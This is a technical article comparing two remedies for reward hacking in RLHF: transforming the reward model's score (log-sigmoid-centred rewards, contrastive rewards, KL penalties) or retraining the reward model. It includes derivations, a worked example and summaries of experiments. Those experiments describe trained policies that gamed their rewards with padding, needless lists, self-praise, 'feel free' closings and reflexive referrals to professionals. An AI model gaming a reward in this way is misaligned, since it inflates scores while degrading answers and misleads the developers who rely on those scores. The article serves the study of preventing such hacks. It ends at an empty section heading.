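# Transforming the Reward or Retraining the Reward Model: Which Keeps More Capability When a Reward Hack Is Suppressed

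## Reward hacking, the two places to intervene, and how to compare them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements instead of fixed right answers. People, or another model standing in for them, compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons so that it can score any answer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy, until its answers score higher. Because the reward model is only an estimate of what people want, the policy can raise its score in ways that leave its answers no better or make them worse, which is called reward hacking.

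Developers who notice reward hacking can intervene in two places. They can keep the reward model and change how training uses its score, for example by capping it, measuring it against a reference answer, or penalizing the policy more for drifting from its starting point. Or they can train a different reward model. Either approach can eliminate a hack, but so can keeping the policy at its starting point, where it learns nothing. Fixes should therefore be compared by how much genuine improvement they preserve.

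### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, uses three steps that became the standard recipe. The first is supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations, which produces the SFT model that the other two steps start from. The second produces a reward model, which is typically the SFT model with its final layer removed and a single number as its output, as *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes. The third is reinforcement learning.

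The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links scores to choices. It puts the probability that a judge picks answer A over answer B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer's chance rises to 73% with a score gap of 1 and 95% with a gap of 3. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. The formula uses only score differences, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted preference. A raw score of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of an ordinary answer to the same prompt.

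In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) is the action. The missing component, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out, is the reward function, which developers have to build from data. With the reward model filling that gap, training maximises

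E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT),

where x is the prompt, y the answer and π the policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the SFT model's, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the policy that solves this problem exactly:

π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's SFT probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the SFT model writes a concise answer and a padded version equally often, and the reward model scores the padded one one point higher. The optimal policy then writes about 2.7 padded answers for every concise one at β = 1, and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

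Real training only approaches this optimum. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward of a half-written answer. It makes a token more probable when the outcome is better than the critic predicted, and it limits how far one update can move the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Standard GRPO also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

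### Score up, quality down

Answer length is a standard example of reward hacking. If the longer answer was usually the better one in the preference pairs, a reward model can learn that longer is always better, and the policy then pads its answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention policies they had seen in earlier experiments in the InstructGPT setting, which wrote very long answers when short ones would have been preferable.

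Their own study put a curve on the general phenomenon. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and on 90,000 of these they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy then trained against each proxy with PPO, and the large model's score, the gold reward, served as the truth. Proxy reward kept climbing. Gold reward climbed with it for a while, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

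R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

with constants a and b that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller b and nearly the same a, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher. Overoptimisation does not need a separate reward model, either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that train the policy on preference pairs directly, with GPT-4 win rates as the gold measure.

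Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different faults. Random error in the proxy wastes part of the optimisation effort, but under their assumptions it cannot by itself turn a gain into a loss. They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which rules such as "longer is better" no longer hold. If they are right, developers can either keep the policy from producing such answers or make the reward model more accurate on them, which is roughly the choice between transforming the reward and retraining the reward model. However, the gold reward in this experiment is itself a learned model, so a hack that both models scored highly would have been counted as an improvement.

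### What each fix changes

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups remedies for reward hacking by whether they reduce the information lost in the reward, restrain the optimisation, or let the evaluator and policy evolve together. For choosing between transforming the reward and retraining the reward model, it is more useful to compare what new information each fix adds.

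An order-preserving transformation passes the score through a fixed increasing function before the policy trains on it. The log-sigmoid-centred transformation (LSC), for instance, takes the logarithm of the sigmoid of the centred reward, which is the answer's score minus a reference answer's score. If the reward model ranks the padded answer above the concise one, the transformed reward does too. The transformation changes only how much more reward the padded answer gets. If all rewards are squeezed between 0 and 1, no answer's odds against another can grow by more than a factor of exp(1/β) at the optimum. At β = 0.1 that factor is still about 22,000, so bounding the reward does little by itself unless β is large or training stops well short of the optimum.

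Raising β belongs in the same group. In the formula for the optimum, doubling β has the same effect as halving every reward, and it holds back good changes along with bad ones. The effect of a transformation also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO already subtracts the group average, so centring rewards on a reference answer changes nothing unless a nonlinear function is applied afterwards.

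Additive penalties bring new information into the reward, namely someone's knowledge that a given behaviour is a hack. A deduction for needless lists, for example, can put a plain answer above one with a list, reversing the reward model's ranking without changing its weights. A check by a stronger judge works similarly, but nobody has to name the behaviour in advance.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how the judge's strength affects reward hacking. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, a language model judges whether each criterion is met, and the weighted total is the reward. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), then measured the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of three frontier models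 unanimously rejected. On medical prompts, this share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one, so the strong judge gave much less false credit but still a substantial amount.

Reward-side retraining changes the scorer itself, and four rather different things go under that name.

- Developers can keep the data and change the objective or the architecture. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles of reward models and information-theoretic reward modelling as the prevalent methods of this sort.
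- They can add preference pairs aimed at the hack, such as a concise answer marked as better than its padded twin. This brings in the same knowledge as a penalty, but the reward model has to generalise from it.
- They can collect more data of the ordinary kind.
- They can refit the reward model during training, on fresh comparisons of the answers that the policy now writes.

Adding more ordinary data raises gold reward slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that, in an idealised model with normally distributed rewards, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Going from a thousand to a million comparisons therefore raises the ceiling by about 40%. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000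 comparisons. It fitted well (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), although a plain logarithm fitted that proxy almost as well. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning, which could give different figures.

Gao and colleagues extrapolate from their curve to estimate the effect of refitting the reward model. Splitting a run into k stages, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold reward by b · d · log k. The gain comes entirely from reducing the term that makes the curve turn down, and the losses to random error remain. They assumed that the constants stay the same from one stage to the next and left this for others to test.

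### What counts as capability

Experiments on these fixes use "quality" to mean several different measurements. The most common is win rate, which is how often a judge picks the trained policy's answer over the SFT model's. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* used human labellers as judges and compared against the outputs of a 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Most later work uses a language model as the judge. That judge may share the reward model's bias toward length or a confident tone, in which case reward hacking raises the win rate. Gold reward has the same problem because it is also a learned score.

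Benchmarks with a marking scheme are steadier, but they miss whatever the scheme leaves out. In one comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, made after training with a stronger judge, rubric-based judges preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that completeness rose by 1.07 while conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of some statement, so the policy had little reason to leave things out.

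Task accuracy, such as the share of maths problems with the right final answer, is much harder to inflate. But it doesn't measure the quality of open-ended writing, and it counts a correct guess as much as a reasoned answer. Tests of skills outside the training task detect damage that the other measures miss, though some of that damage may come from ordinary specialisation rather than the hack.

### What an unchecked hack costs

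A fix is worth making only if it does less harm than leaving the reward hack alone. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the harm of an unfixed hack by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two datasets: VerInstruct, which contains instructions with checkable constraints, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions. One judge scored each answer against its rubric. A second judge checked for a single irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the reward whenever it was present. The features were certain words, a fixed output format, a warm closing tone, and self-praise in the answer. The researchers logged the two parts of the reward separately and saw the rubric score stall or fall while the total kept rising.

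Six of the eight runs ended in hacking. In one, the policy began ending its answers with "feel free" phrases. In the self-praise runs, it added remarks about how well the answer met the request. The table compares those six runs with runs without the bonus. The in-domain column shows the strict score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the VerInstruct runs and the HealthBench score for the others. Arena-Hard and WritingBench test general ability.

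| Run | In-domain | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct: before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| VerInstruct: no bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| VerInstruct: certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct: self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct: fixed format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench: before training | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| HealthBench: no bonus | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
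| HealthBench: certain words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench: self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| HealthBench: warm tone | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |

On instruction following, all three hacked policies finished below the model they started from. On the medical questions, clean training gained 4.6 points. The policy that hacked by word choice gained only 1.6 and the one that hacked by tone 0.4, while the one that hacked by self-praise finished 6.7 points below the starting model. The capability lost therefore varies greatly between hacks, and a fix that itself reduces capability could easily do more damage than a mild hack.

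The Arena-Hard scores are somewhat suspect. The VerInstruct self-praise run has the worst IFBench score in its group but the best Arena-Hard score, 10.5 against 8.5 for clean training. Wang, Hao and colleagues think the language model that judges Arena-Hard by comparing pairs of answers may favor the hack. Anyone relying on that benchmark alone would have picked the most damaged of the four policies. Some of the writing loss is unrelated to hacking, since clean training on medical questions lowered the WritingBench score from 4.5 to 4.1.

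These results come from one small model, and the paper reports no repeat training runs with different seeds. The flaws in a real reward model are also less clear-cut than a bonus added on purpose.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Suppose a penalty cuts needless lists from 60% of answers to 5%, while a retrained reward model cuts them to 30%, and the penalised policy has the lower win rate. This doesn't show which method is better, because the penalty also suppressed the hack more. A fair comparison matches suppression by weakening the penalty until it also leaves needless lists in 30% of answers. It is better still to run each fix at several strengths and plot capability against the frequency of the hack. That frequency should come from counting the behaviour directly, not from the reward model under repair. KL divergence is not a good substitute for this count. Gao and colleagues found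 that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than picking the best of n samples does, for a similar relation between proxy and gold reward, and they warn against using KL to compare optimisation methods. Two fixes that change the reward in different ways may well differ in KL too.

Both methods also need tuning. A new reward model usually scores on a different scale, so the old β no longer has the same effect. Aouad and colleagues find that the KL budget should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a reward model trained on more data should get a larger budget. An experiment that retrains the reward model but leaves β unchanged may therefore understate what retraining can do. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and compare a carefully fitted reward model with a penalty left at its default setting.

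The choice of checkpoint also affects the comparison. With the weak judge, the policy of Mahmoud and colleagues reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Comparing peaks may make the fix look unnecessary, since stopping early would have done as well, while comparing final checkpoints makes it look essential. Both comparisons are informative, but a developer without a gold measure would not know to stop at the peak, because the training judge's own score in the same experiments was highest at or next to the last checkpoint. Short runs can also mislead. In the experiments of Wang, Hao and colleagues, the hack set in as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, so a comparison that ended at step 300 would have missed both self-praise runs, which were the most damaging.

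Finally, reinforcement learning on language models is noisy, and two runs that differ only in their random seed can end a point or two apart on a benchmark. The whole gain from clean training on IFBench was 1.6 points. If each fix is run only once, a gap of that size between them is weak evidence that one is better.

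## Log-sigmoid-centred rewards: derivation, worked example and experiment

Preference data records only which answers people chose, so it does not determine which increasing function of the reward model's score the policy should train on. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, specified what training should achieve and derived the log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) reward from that goal.

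### Deriving the transformation

Suppose someone sampled answers from the SFT model and kept only the good ones. Wang and colleagues take the surviving answers as the target for training. With G = 1 meaning that an answer is good, Bayes' rule gives their distribution:

π_target(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · p(G = 1 | x, y).

The symbol ∝ means the right-hand side still needs to be divided by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one. An answer that is certainly good keeps its full SFT weight, and an answer with a 10% chance of being good keeps a tenth of it. Raising the last factor to the power 1/β makes the filter stricter or looser, depending on β.

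Training on some reward u with a KL penalty leads, at the optimum, to π_SFT(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/β), again up to a constant. The two expressions match if exp(u) equals the probability that the answer is good, so the reward has to be

u(x, y) = log p(G = 1 | x, y).

That leaves the meaning of "good". Wang and colleagues call an answer good if a judge would prefer it to a reference answer for the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model gives this probability as σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. Substituting it gives LSC:

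u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

The derivation assumes that the reward model's preference probabilities are right. If the model gives a padded answer a 95% chance of beating the reference, the target distribution keeps nearly all the padded answers. Any protection LSC offers against reward hacking therefore comes from the shape of the function, not from its derivation.

The slope of LSC at a centred reward of c is 1 − σ(c), which is 0.88 at −2, 0.5 at the reference and 0.05 at +3. Well below the reference, an extra point of score adds almost a full point of reward. Above it, further points add less and less, and the reward never rises past zero. The reward has no lower limit, so very bad answers still receive a large penalty.

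Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores are 4.6 and 6.9 points above the reference's. At β = 1, this 2.3-point gap multiplies the better answer's odds against the other by e^2.3, or about 10. Under LSC, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already a good answer, a reader would barely notice the difference between the two, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably detect it.

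### Why the score needs a reference

The constant that preference data leaves open for each prompt does not affect training on raw scores, since it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor and cancels out. It does matter when the scores pass through a curved function such as the log-sigmoid. Suppose three answers deserve scores of −2, 0 and +3, but the reward model happens to add 10 to every answer to this prompt. The log-sigmoid of 8, 10 and 13 is −0.0003, −0.00005 and −0.000002, which leaves the policy almost nothing to learn from. If the reward model subtracts 10 instead, the log-sigmoid returns almost exactly −12, −10 and −7, so the transformation has almost no effect. Subtracting a reference answer's score before applying the log-sigmoid removes the constant.

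Wang and colleagues tested centring and the log-sigmoid separately on their helpfulness task. Centring alone left performance unchanged, as expected from the algebra. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw score.

The reference also determines where the reward starts to flatten. If it is too low, the reward levels off while the policy still has plenty to learn, whereas LSC reduces to the raw score when the reference is too high. Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that represents a good answer, is within the policy's reach and falls where the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. Their default is the 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores on the prompt, which is about one standard deviation above the mean if the scores are normally distributed. To estimate it, they sampled 64 answers per prompt and trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation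 of the scores. For harmlessness, they used a simpler reference, variations on the reply "I can't answer that".

*InfAlign* (2024) calibrates each score against the base policy's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than against a single reference. It then applies a second function that depends on how developers will sample answers after training.

### A worked example

This invented example has one prompt and three possible answers. The SFT model writes a mediocre answer 70% of the time, a good one 25% of the time and a hacked one, full of needless lists, 5% of the time. Their centred scores are −2, 0 and +3, so the reward model ranks the hack first. The good answer scores 0 because the reference is the 85th percentile, and good answers span the 70th to the 95th.

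With raw scores and β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the three SFT probabilities by e^(−2) = 0.135, e^0 = 1 and e^3 = 20.1. The products are 0.095, 0.250 and 1.004, which sum to 1.349. Dividing each by this total gives 7% mediocre, 19% good and 74% hacked answers.

Under LSC at β = 1, the exponential undoes the logarithm, so the multipliers are the sigmoids, which are 0.119, 0.5 and 0.953. The products are 0.083, 0.125 and 0.048. Dividing them by their total, 0.256, gives a policy that produces 33% mediocre, 49% good and 19% hacked answers. The table shows the same calculation for every case, with the products in the order mediocre, good, hack.

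| Reward | β | Products before dividing | Mediocre | Good | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Raw scores −2, 0, +3 | 1 | 0.095, 0.250, 1.004 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| LSC of −2, 0, +3 | 1 | 0.083, 0.125, 0.048 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Raw scores −2, 0, +3 | 3 | 0.359, 0.250, 0.136 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Retrained, scores −2, 0, −1 | 1 | 0.095, 0.250, 0.018 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
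| Retrained and blurred, scores −1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0.258, 0.250, 0.018 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| LSC of −2, 0, +3 | 0.1 | 0.0000000004, 0.0002, 0.031 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Raw scores with β = 3 suppress the hack about as much as LSC does with β = 1, but they give only 34% good answers, compared with 49% for LSC. Raising β shrinks every gap between scores by the same proportion. With raw scores, going from β = 1 to β = 3 cuts the growth in the hack's odds against the good answer from a factor of 20 to 2.7, but it also cuts the growth in the good answer's odds against the mediocre one from 7.4 to 1.9. With LSC at β = 1, these factors are 1.9 and 4.2. In this example, raw scores give at most 34% good answers at any β, while LSC reaches 54% at a β of about 0.6, though with 32% hacks.

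The advantage depends on the top-scoring answer being a hack. If the answer with a score of +3 were excellent instead, LSC would still have cut its share from 74% to 19%. LSC helps only where very high scores are less trustworthy than moderate ones.

Moving the reference also changes the result. With the mediocre answer as the reference, the centred scores become 0, 2 and 5, and LSC gives 36% good answers and 8% hacks. With the hack as the reference, the scores become −5, −3 and 0, and LSC gives 29% good answers and 60% hacks. The hack would become the reference by default if it made up more than 15% of the SFT model's answers, because the 85th percentile would then be a hacked answer. LSC therefore works best on hacks that are rare before reinforcement learning starts.

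Suppose developers retrain the reward model so that it scores the hack at −1 and leaves the other scores unchanged. Good answers rise to 69% and hacks stay at their starting share of 5%, which is the best result in the table. But retraining can also make other judgements less accurate, as it has for some reward models. If it halves the score gap between the good and the mediocre answer, good answers fall to 48%, slightly below LSC, although hacks fall to 3%.

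Part of that loss comes from leaving β unchanged. Halving β to 0.5 makes up for the smaller gap and gives 71% good answers with 2% hacks. The loss is permanent only if the gap closes completely. With scores of 0, 0 and −1, the reward model gives good and mediocre answers the same score, and no value of β can raise the share of good answers above 26%.

The last row shows how LSC fails. LSC limits the factor by which the hack's odds against a reference-level answer can grow to 2^(1/β), which is 2 at β = 1 but 1,024 at β = 0.1. In the example at β = 0.1, the hack's odds against the good answer grow by a factor of about 630, from 1:5 to about 126:1, so 99% of answers contain the hack.

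### A wrong ranking survives the transformation

No strictly increasing transformation can reverse a wrong ranking, so if the reward model scores a hack above a good answer to the same prompt, the optimal policy still raises the hack's probability relative to the good answer's. In the example, LSC has a slope of 0.05 at the hack's score, so a policy that has begun to add lists gets little extra reward for making them longer. The small slope delays and weakens the hack but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

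A transformation also cannot reduce a hack that the reward model ranks first below its share in the SFT model, because that hack gets the largest multiplier and normalising the probabilities divides by the average multiplier. In the example this floor is 5%, and a transformation reaches it only in the limit of very large β, where good answers are back at 25%. The retrained model reaches practically the same 5% with 69% good answers. To make a top-ranked hack rarer than it was before training, a developer has to change the ranking by retraining, an additive penalty or a second reward.

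The size of the gaps between rewards matters less if the ranking is right. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that any reward that ranks answers in their true order leads to an optimal policy better than the starting one. This guarantee still holds after LSC is applied to a reward model that ranks answers correctly, but LSC cannot extend it to a model that ranks a hack first.

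Errors at the top of the ranking do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, a paper that shares two authors with the LSC work, calculated this for an idealised case. They let true quality run evenly from 0 to 1 and let the proxy shuffle answers without changing the overall spread of scores. The average true quality after training is then

∫ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β · (e^(1/β) − 1)), with u running from 0 to 1,

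where q(u) is the true quality of the answers that the proxy scores at u. The exponential gives the top of the scale far more weight than the bottom. At β = 1 the top tenth of proxy scores carries 15% of the weight, and at β = 0.1 it carries 63%. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the ranking of the best answers, the win rate looked acceptable at a small KL divergence and collapsed as it grew. When they kept only the top 10% in the right order and scrambled the rest, the win rate quickly approached the best possible curve at moderate KL.

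These exact calculations involve no trained policy, but they are relevant to both kinds of fix. A hack that the reward model ranks first is an error at the top of the ranking, where errors do the most harm when the KL penalty is light. LSC reduces the weight of the top, and a better reward model corrects the order there. The calculations also suggest that retraining may do little harm if it leaves the reward model unable to tell bad answers from mediocre ones, but does a lot if it makes the model confuse good answers with excellent ones.

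Flattening the reward at high scores has a similar drawback. The extreme case is a hard cap, which gives every answer above some score the same reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) compared such a cap with its own threshold-based reward and found that the cap reduced hacking but erased the differences among high-scoring answers, sometimes leaving alignment worse than with no shaping. LSC always gives different scores different rewards, but far above the reference the differences are so small that training noise could easily obscure them.

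### The PaLM 2 experiment

Wang and colleagues tested LSC on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each example, a human chose between two candidate replies to a conversation. The helpfulness set has 44,000 examples and the harmlessness set has 42,000. They used half of each set to fit the reward models, which were T5-base networks with 220 million parameters, and the other half for reinforcement learning. The policy was PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google model that they first fine-tuned on the preferred helpfulness replies. They ran PPO for 20,000 steps with raw rewards and with LSC, testing each at eight KL strengths for helpfulness and six for harmlessness.

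Two models evaluated the results. One was a much larger T5-XXL reward model, fitted to the same preference data but never used to train the policy. An answer won on helpfulness if its T5-XXL score beat the 85th percentile of SFT answers, and on harmlessness if it beat the 95th. The other was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, which compared each answer with a random SFT answer eight times in each order. The majority verdict decided the winner.

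LSC had a higher win rate than raw rewards at every KL level plotted, for both properties and with both evaluators. The evaluators have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. The T5-XXL evaluator was trained on the same human choices as the training reward model, so it could have learned the same bias towards lists. The PaLM 2 evaluator wasn't trained on those choices, but it belongs to the same model family as the policy. Each point on the curves is a separately trained policy, so the pattern doesn't depend on a single training run.

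They also counted the hacks directly. For helpfulness, they counted answers in list format. For harmlessness, they counted answers that mentioned a therapist, doctor, lawyer or similar professional, because policies trained on raw rewards had drifted toward advising users to talk to one whatever the question. Both hacks became common under raw rewards and were much less frequent under LSC. The second count is crude, since seeing a doctor is sometimes the right advice.

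The scores support the same conclusion. In pairs of policies with about the same KL divergence, the LSC policy wrote fewer answers with very high scores and fewer with very low scores. Very low scores are rarer because LSC gives little reward for improving answers that already score well, so training focuses more on prompts where the policy does badly. This effect has little to do with hacking, but it probably accounts for some of the gain in win rate.

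Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, give some reason to take that second effect seriously. They trained Gemma 2B on the same Anthropic data with the sum of a helpfulness and a harmlessness reward. They transformed only the harmlessness reward, doubling its slope below a threshold and flattening it into a logarithm above it. A Gemma 2 27B judge preferred the result to the untransformed baseline on harmlessness in 75% of the comparisons that were not ties, and on helpfulness in 52%. Removing the flattening slightly reduced harmlessness and slightly increased helpfulness. Removing the steeper slope severely reduced helpfulness, because the policy began to dodge questions. In that setting, most of the benefit came from how the function treated low scores. But a steeper slope on one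 of two rewards also changes the balance between them, so the finding may not apply to LSC with a single reward.

One strength of the PaLM 2 experiment as a comparison between fixes is that Wang and colleagues tuned the KL penalty separately for each method. For helpfulness, the coefficients ran from about 0.09 to 0.29 with raw rewards and from about 0.02 to 0.14 with LSC. LSC needs a lighter penalty to move the policy the same distance from the SFT model because its reward levels off. A developer who switched to LSC and kept the old coefficient would get a policy closer to the SFT model and might wrongly conclude that LSC learns less.

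Given those coefficients, the formula for the optimum explains little here. In the worked example, LSC at β = 0.1 puts nearly all the probability on the hack. Most of the LSC policies were trained with a similar or lighter penalty, yet they wrote fewer lists than the policies trained on raw rewards. PPO training probably stops far short of the theoretical optimum, and the weak push above the reference matters more during training than at the optimum. If so, longer or more aggressive training could erode the benefit.

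The experiment matched policies on KL divergence rather than hack rate. In the worked example, LSC at β = 1 has a KL divergence of 0.32. Raw scores reach the same divergence at a β of about 2.2, where 26% of answers are hacks, against 19% for LSC. Matching on hack rate instead raises the β for raw scores to about 3 and lowers their divergence to 0.16. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) makes the theoretical point that a small move can concentrate a policy on an exploit already close to its starting behaviour, so distance alone doesn't measure exposure to hacking.

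Comparing the PaLM 2 policies at equal rates of shortcut use would probably still have favoured LSC. To use shortcuts as rarely as an LSC policy, a raw-reward policy would need a heavier KL penalty, which would keep it closer to the SFT model. LSC also had the higher win rate at that smaller distance. As long as LSC's win rate doesn't fall between that distance and the original LSC policy's, the original LSC policy has a higher win rate than the raw-reward policy.

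The experiment compared LSC only with the raw reward under various KL penalties. Wang and colleagues describe ensembles, regularised reward models and fresh preference data as complementary to LSC, and they did not test it against a retrained reward model. The experiment therefore supports LSC over a higher KL penalty but leaves open whether the same effort would have achieved more if it had gone into the reward model, which had 220 million parameters and a lot of room for improvement. The result also dates from 2024 and concerns one small policy. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that LSC did worse on another small model, Gemma2-2B, than a reward that drops the logarithm and uses only the sigmoid of the centred reward.

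### Adding rewards as a logical AND

LSC has a second use when developers want answers to be good in several ways at once. Suppose that, for a given prompt and answer, judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent of each other. The probability that an answer is good on both counts is then the product of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

u(x, y) = log σ(r_help − r_help,ref) + log σ(r_harm − r_harm,ref).

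Adding LSC rewards thus favours answers that are both helpful and harmless. With raw rewards, a very high score on one property can make up for a poor score on the other. In an example by Wang and colleagues, answer A would beat the reference 90% of the time on both properties, while answer B would beat it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw rewards sum to about 4.4 for each answer, so training at β = 1 doesn't change the odds between them. Under LSC, A's odds against B grow by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8.

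When two rewards are combined, LSC can reverse the ranking given by their raw sum. If B's stronger probability rises from 99% to 99.5%, the raw sum ranks B above A, but LSC still ranks A well above B. This can happen because LSC preserves each reward model's own ranking, but not necessarily the ranking by their sum. LSC can therefore demote a hack that scores very high on one reward model and poorly on another, without any retraining.

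In the experiment, an answer counted as a win if the T5-XXL evaluator scored it above the SFT median on both properties. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw rewards, and Wang and colleagues tried nine weightings and reported the best. They set the LSC references by a rougher method and thought further tuning might improve them, so the baseline had no tuning disadvantage. LSC beat the baseline at every KL strength in PPO training, and also when they skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 SFT samples.

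At low KL, the policy is still close to the SFT model and hacks little, so reduced hacking can explain little of the lead there. Wang and colleagues attribute that lead mainly to the AND effect. The lead grew much larger at high KL as the baseline began to hack. Summing raw rewards had made the hacking worse because the policy collected very high harmlessness scores and then exploited the helpfulness model harder to make up for lost helpfulness. Some of the improvement in the combined task therefore comes from better aggregation, so a project with only one reward model shouldn't expect gains as large.

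### Contrastive rewards

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, keep the reference and drop the curve. Before training, they sample a few answers to each prompt from the SFT model and score them. During PPO, the reward is the new answer's score minus the average of those scores:

u(x, y) = r(x, y) − mean of r(x, y_1), …, r(x, y_k), with each y_j drawn from the SFT model.

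Centring should not change the optimal policy, so any benefit has to come from the training process. It reduces the variance of PPO's updates. Shen and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting with yes-or-no rewards, that it gives less weight to prompts on which the reward model errs more often. Neither effect can reverse how a hack ranks against other responses.

They tested the method with Llama 7B on dialogue, summarisation and safety data. GPT-4 compared the answers, and human annotators settled the cases where it was undecided. On harmlessness prompts, the contrastive policy beat ordinary PPO in 32.4% of comparisons and lost in 14.7%, with the rest tied. On the safety data, it won 36.7% and lost 30.6%. The summarisation result looks stronger, with 59% wins and 31% losses, but the reported 13% of ties brings the total to 103%. On summaries, the margin over PPO grew with the number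 of reference answers per prompt, from 3 points with one to 15 with three and 28 with five.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the judge. The contrastive policy also scored higher than PPO under two outside reward models, on 54.4% of the dialogue prompts with one and 77.2% with the other, although both models were trained on the same UltraFeedback preference data.

These results seem to conflict with the finding of Wang and colleagues that centring alone does nothing. One possible reason is that Shen and colleagues also rescale the contrastive reward to the original scale, multiplying it by the ratio of the raw reward's running mean to its own. Scaling the reward up acts like lowering β. Early in training, when the policy still writes like the SFT model, the contrastive reward averages close to zero and the factor can be large. The contrastive runs may therefore have trained under a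 weaker effective KL penalty than the PPO runs, in which case part of the gain would come from tuning.

Shen and colleagues measured quality but did not count any particular hack, so their experiment does not show how much hacking was suppressed. In a separate test with Mistral-7B, the contrastive policy scored 6.90 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation and instruction following, against 6.88 for PPO and 6.83 for the starting model. The difference was clearer on adversarial prompts designed to extract dangerous answers, which succeeded 4.3% of the time against the contrastive policy and 11.6% against PPO.

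## Raising the KL penalty: what it suppresses and what it costs

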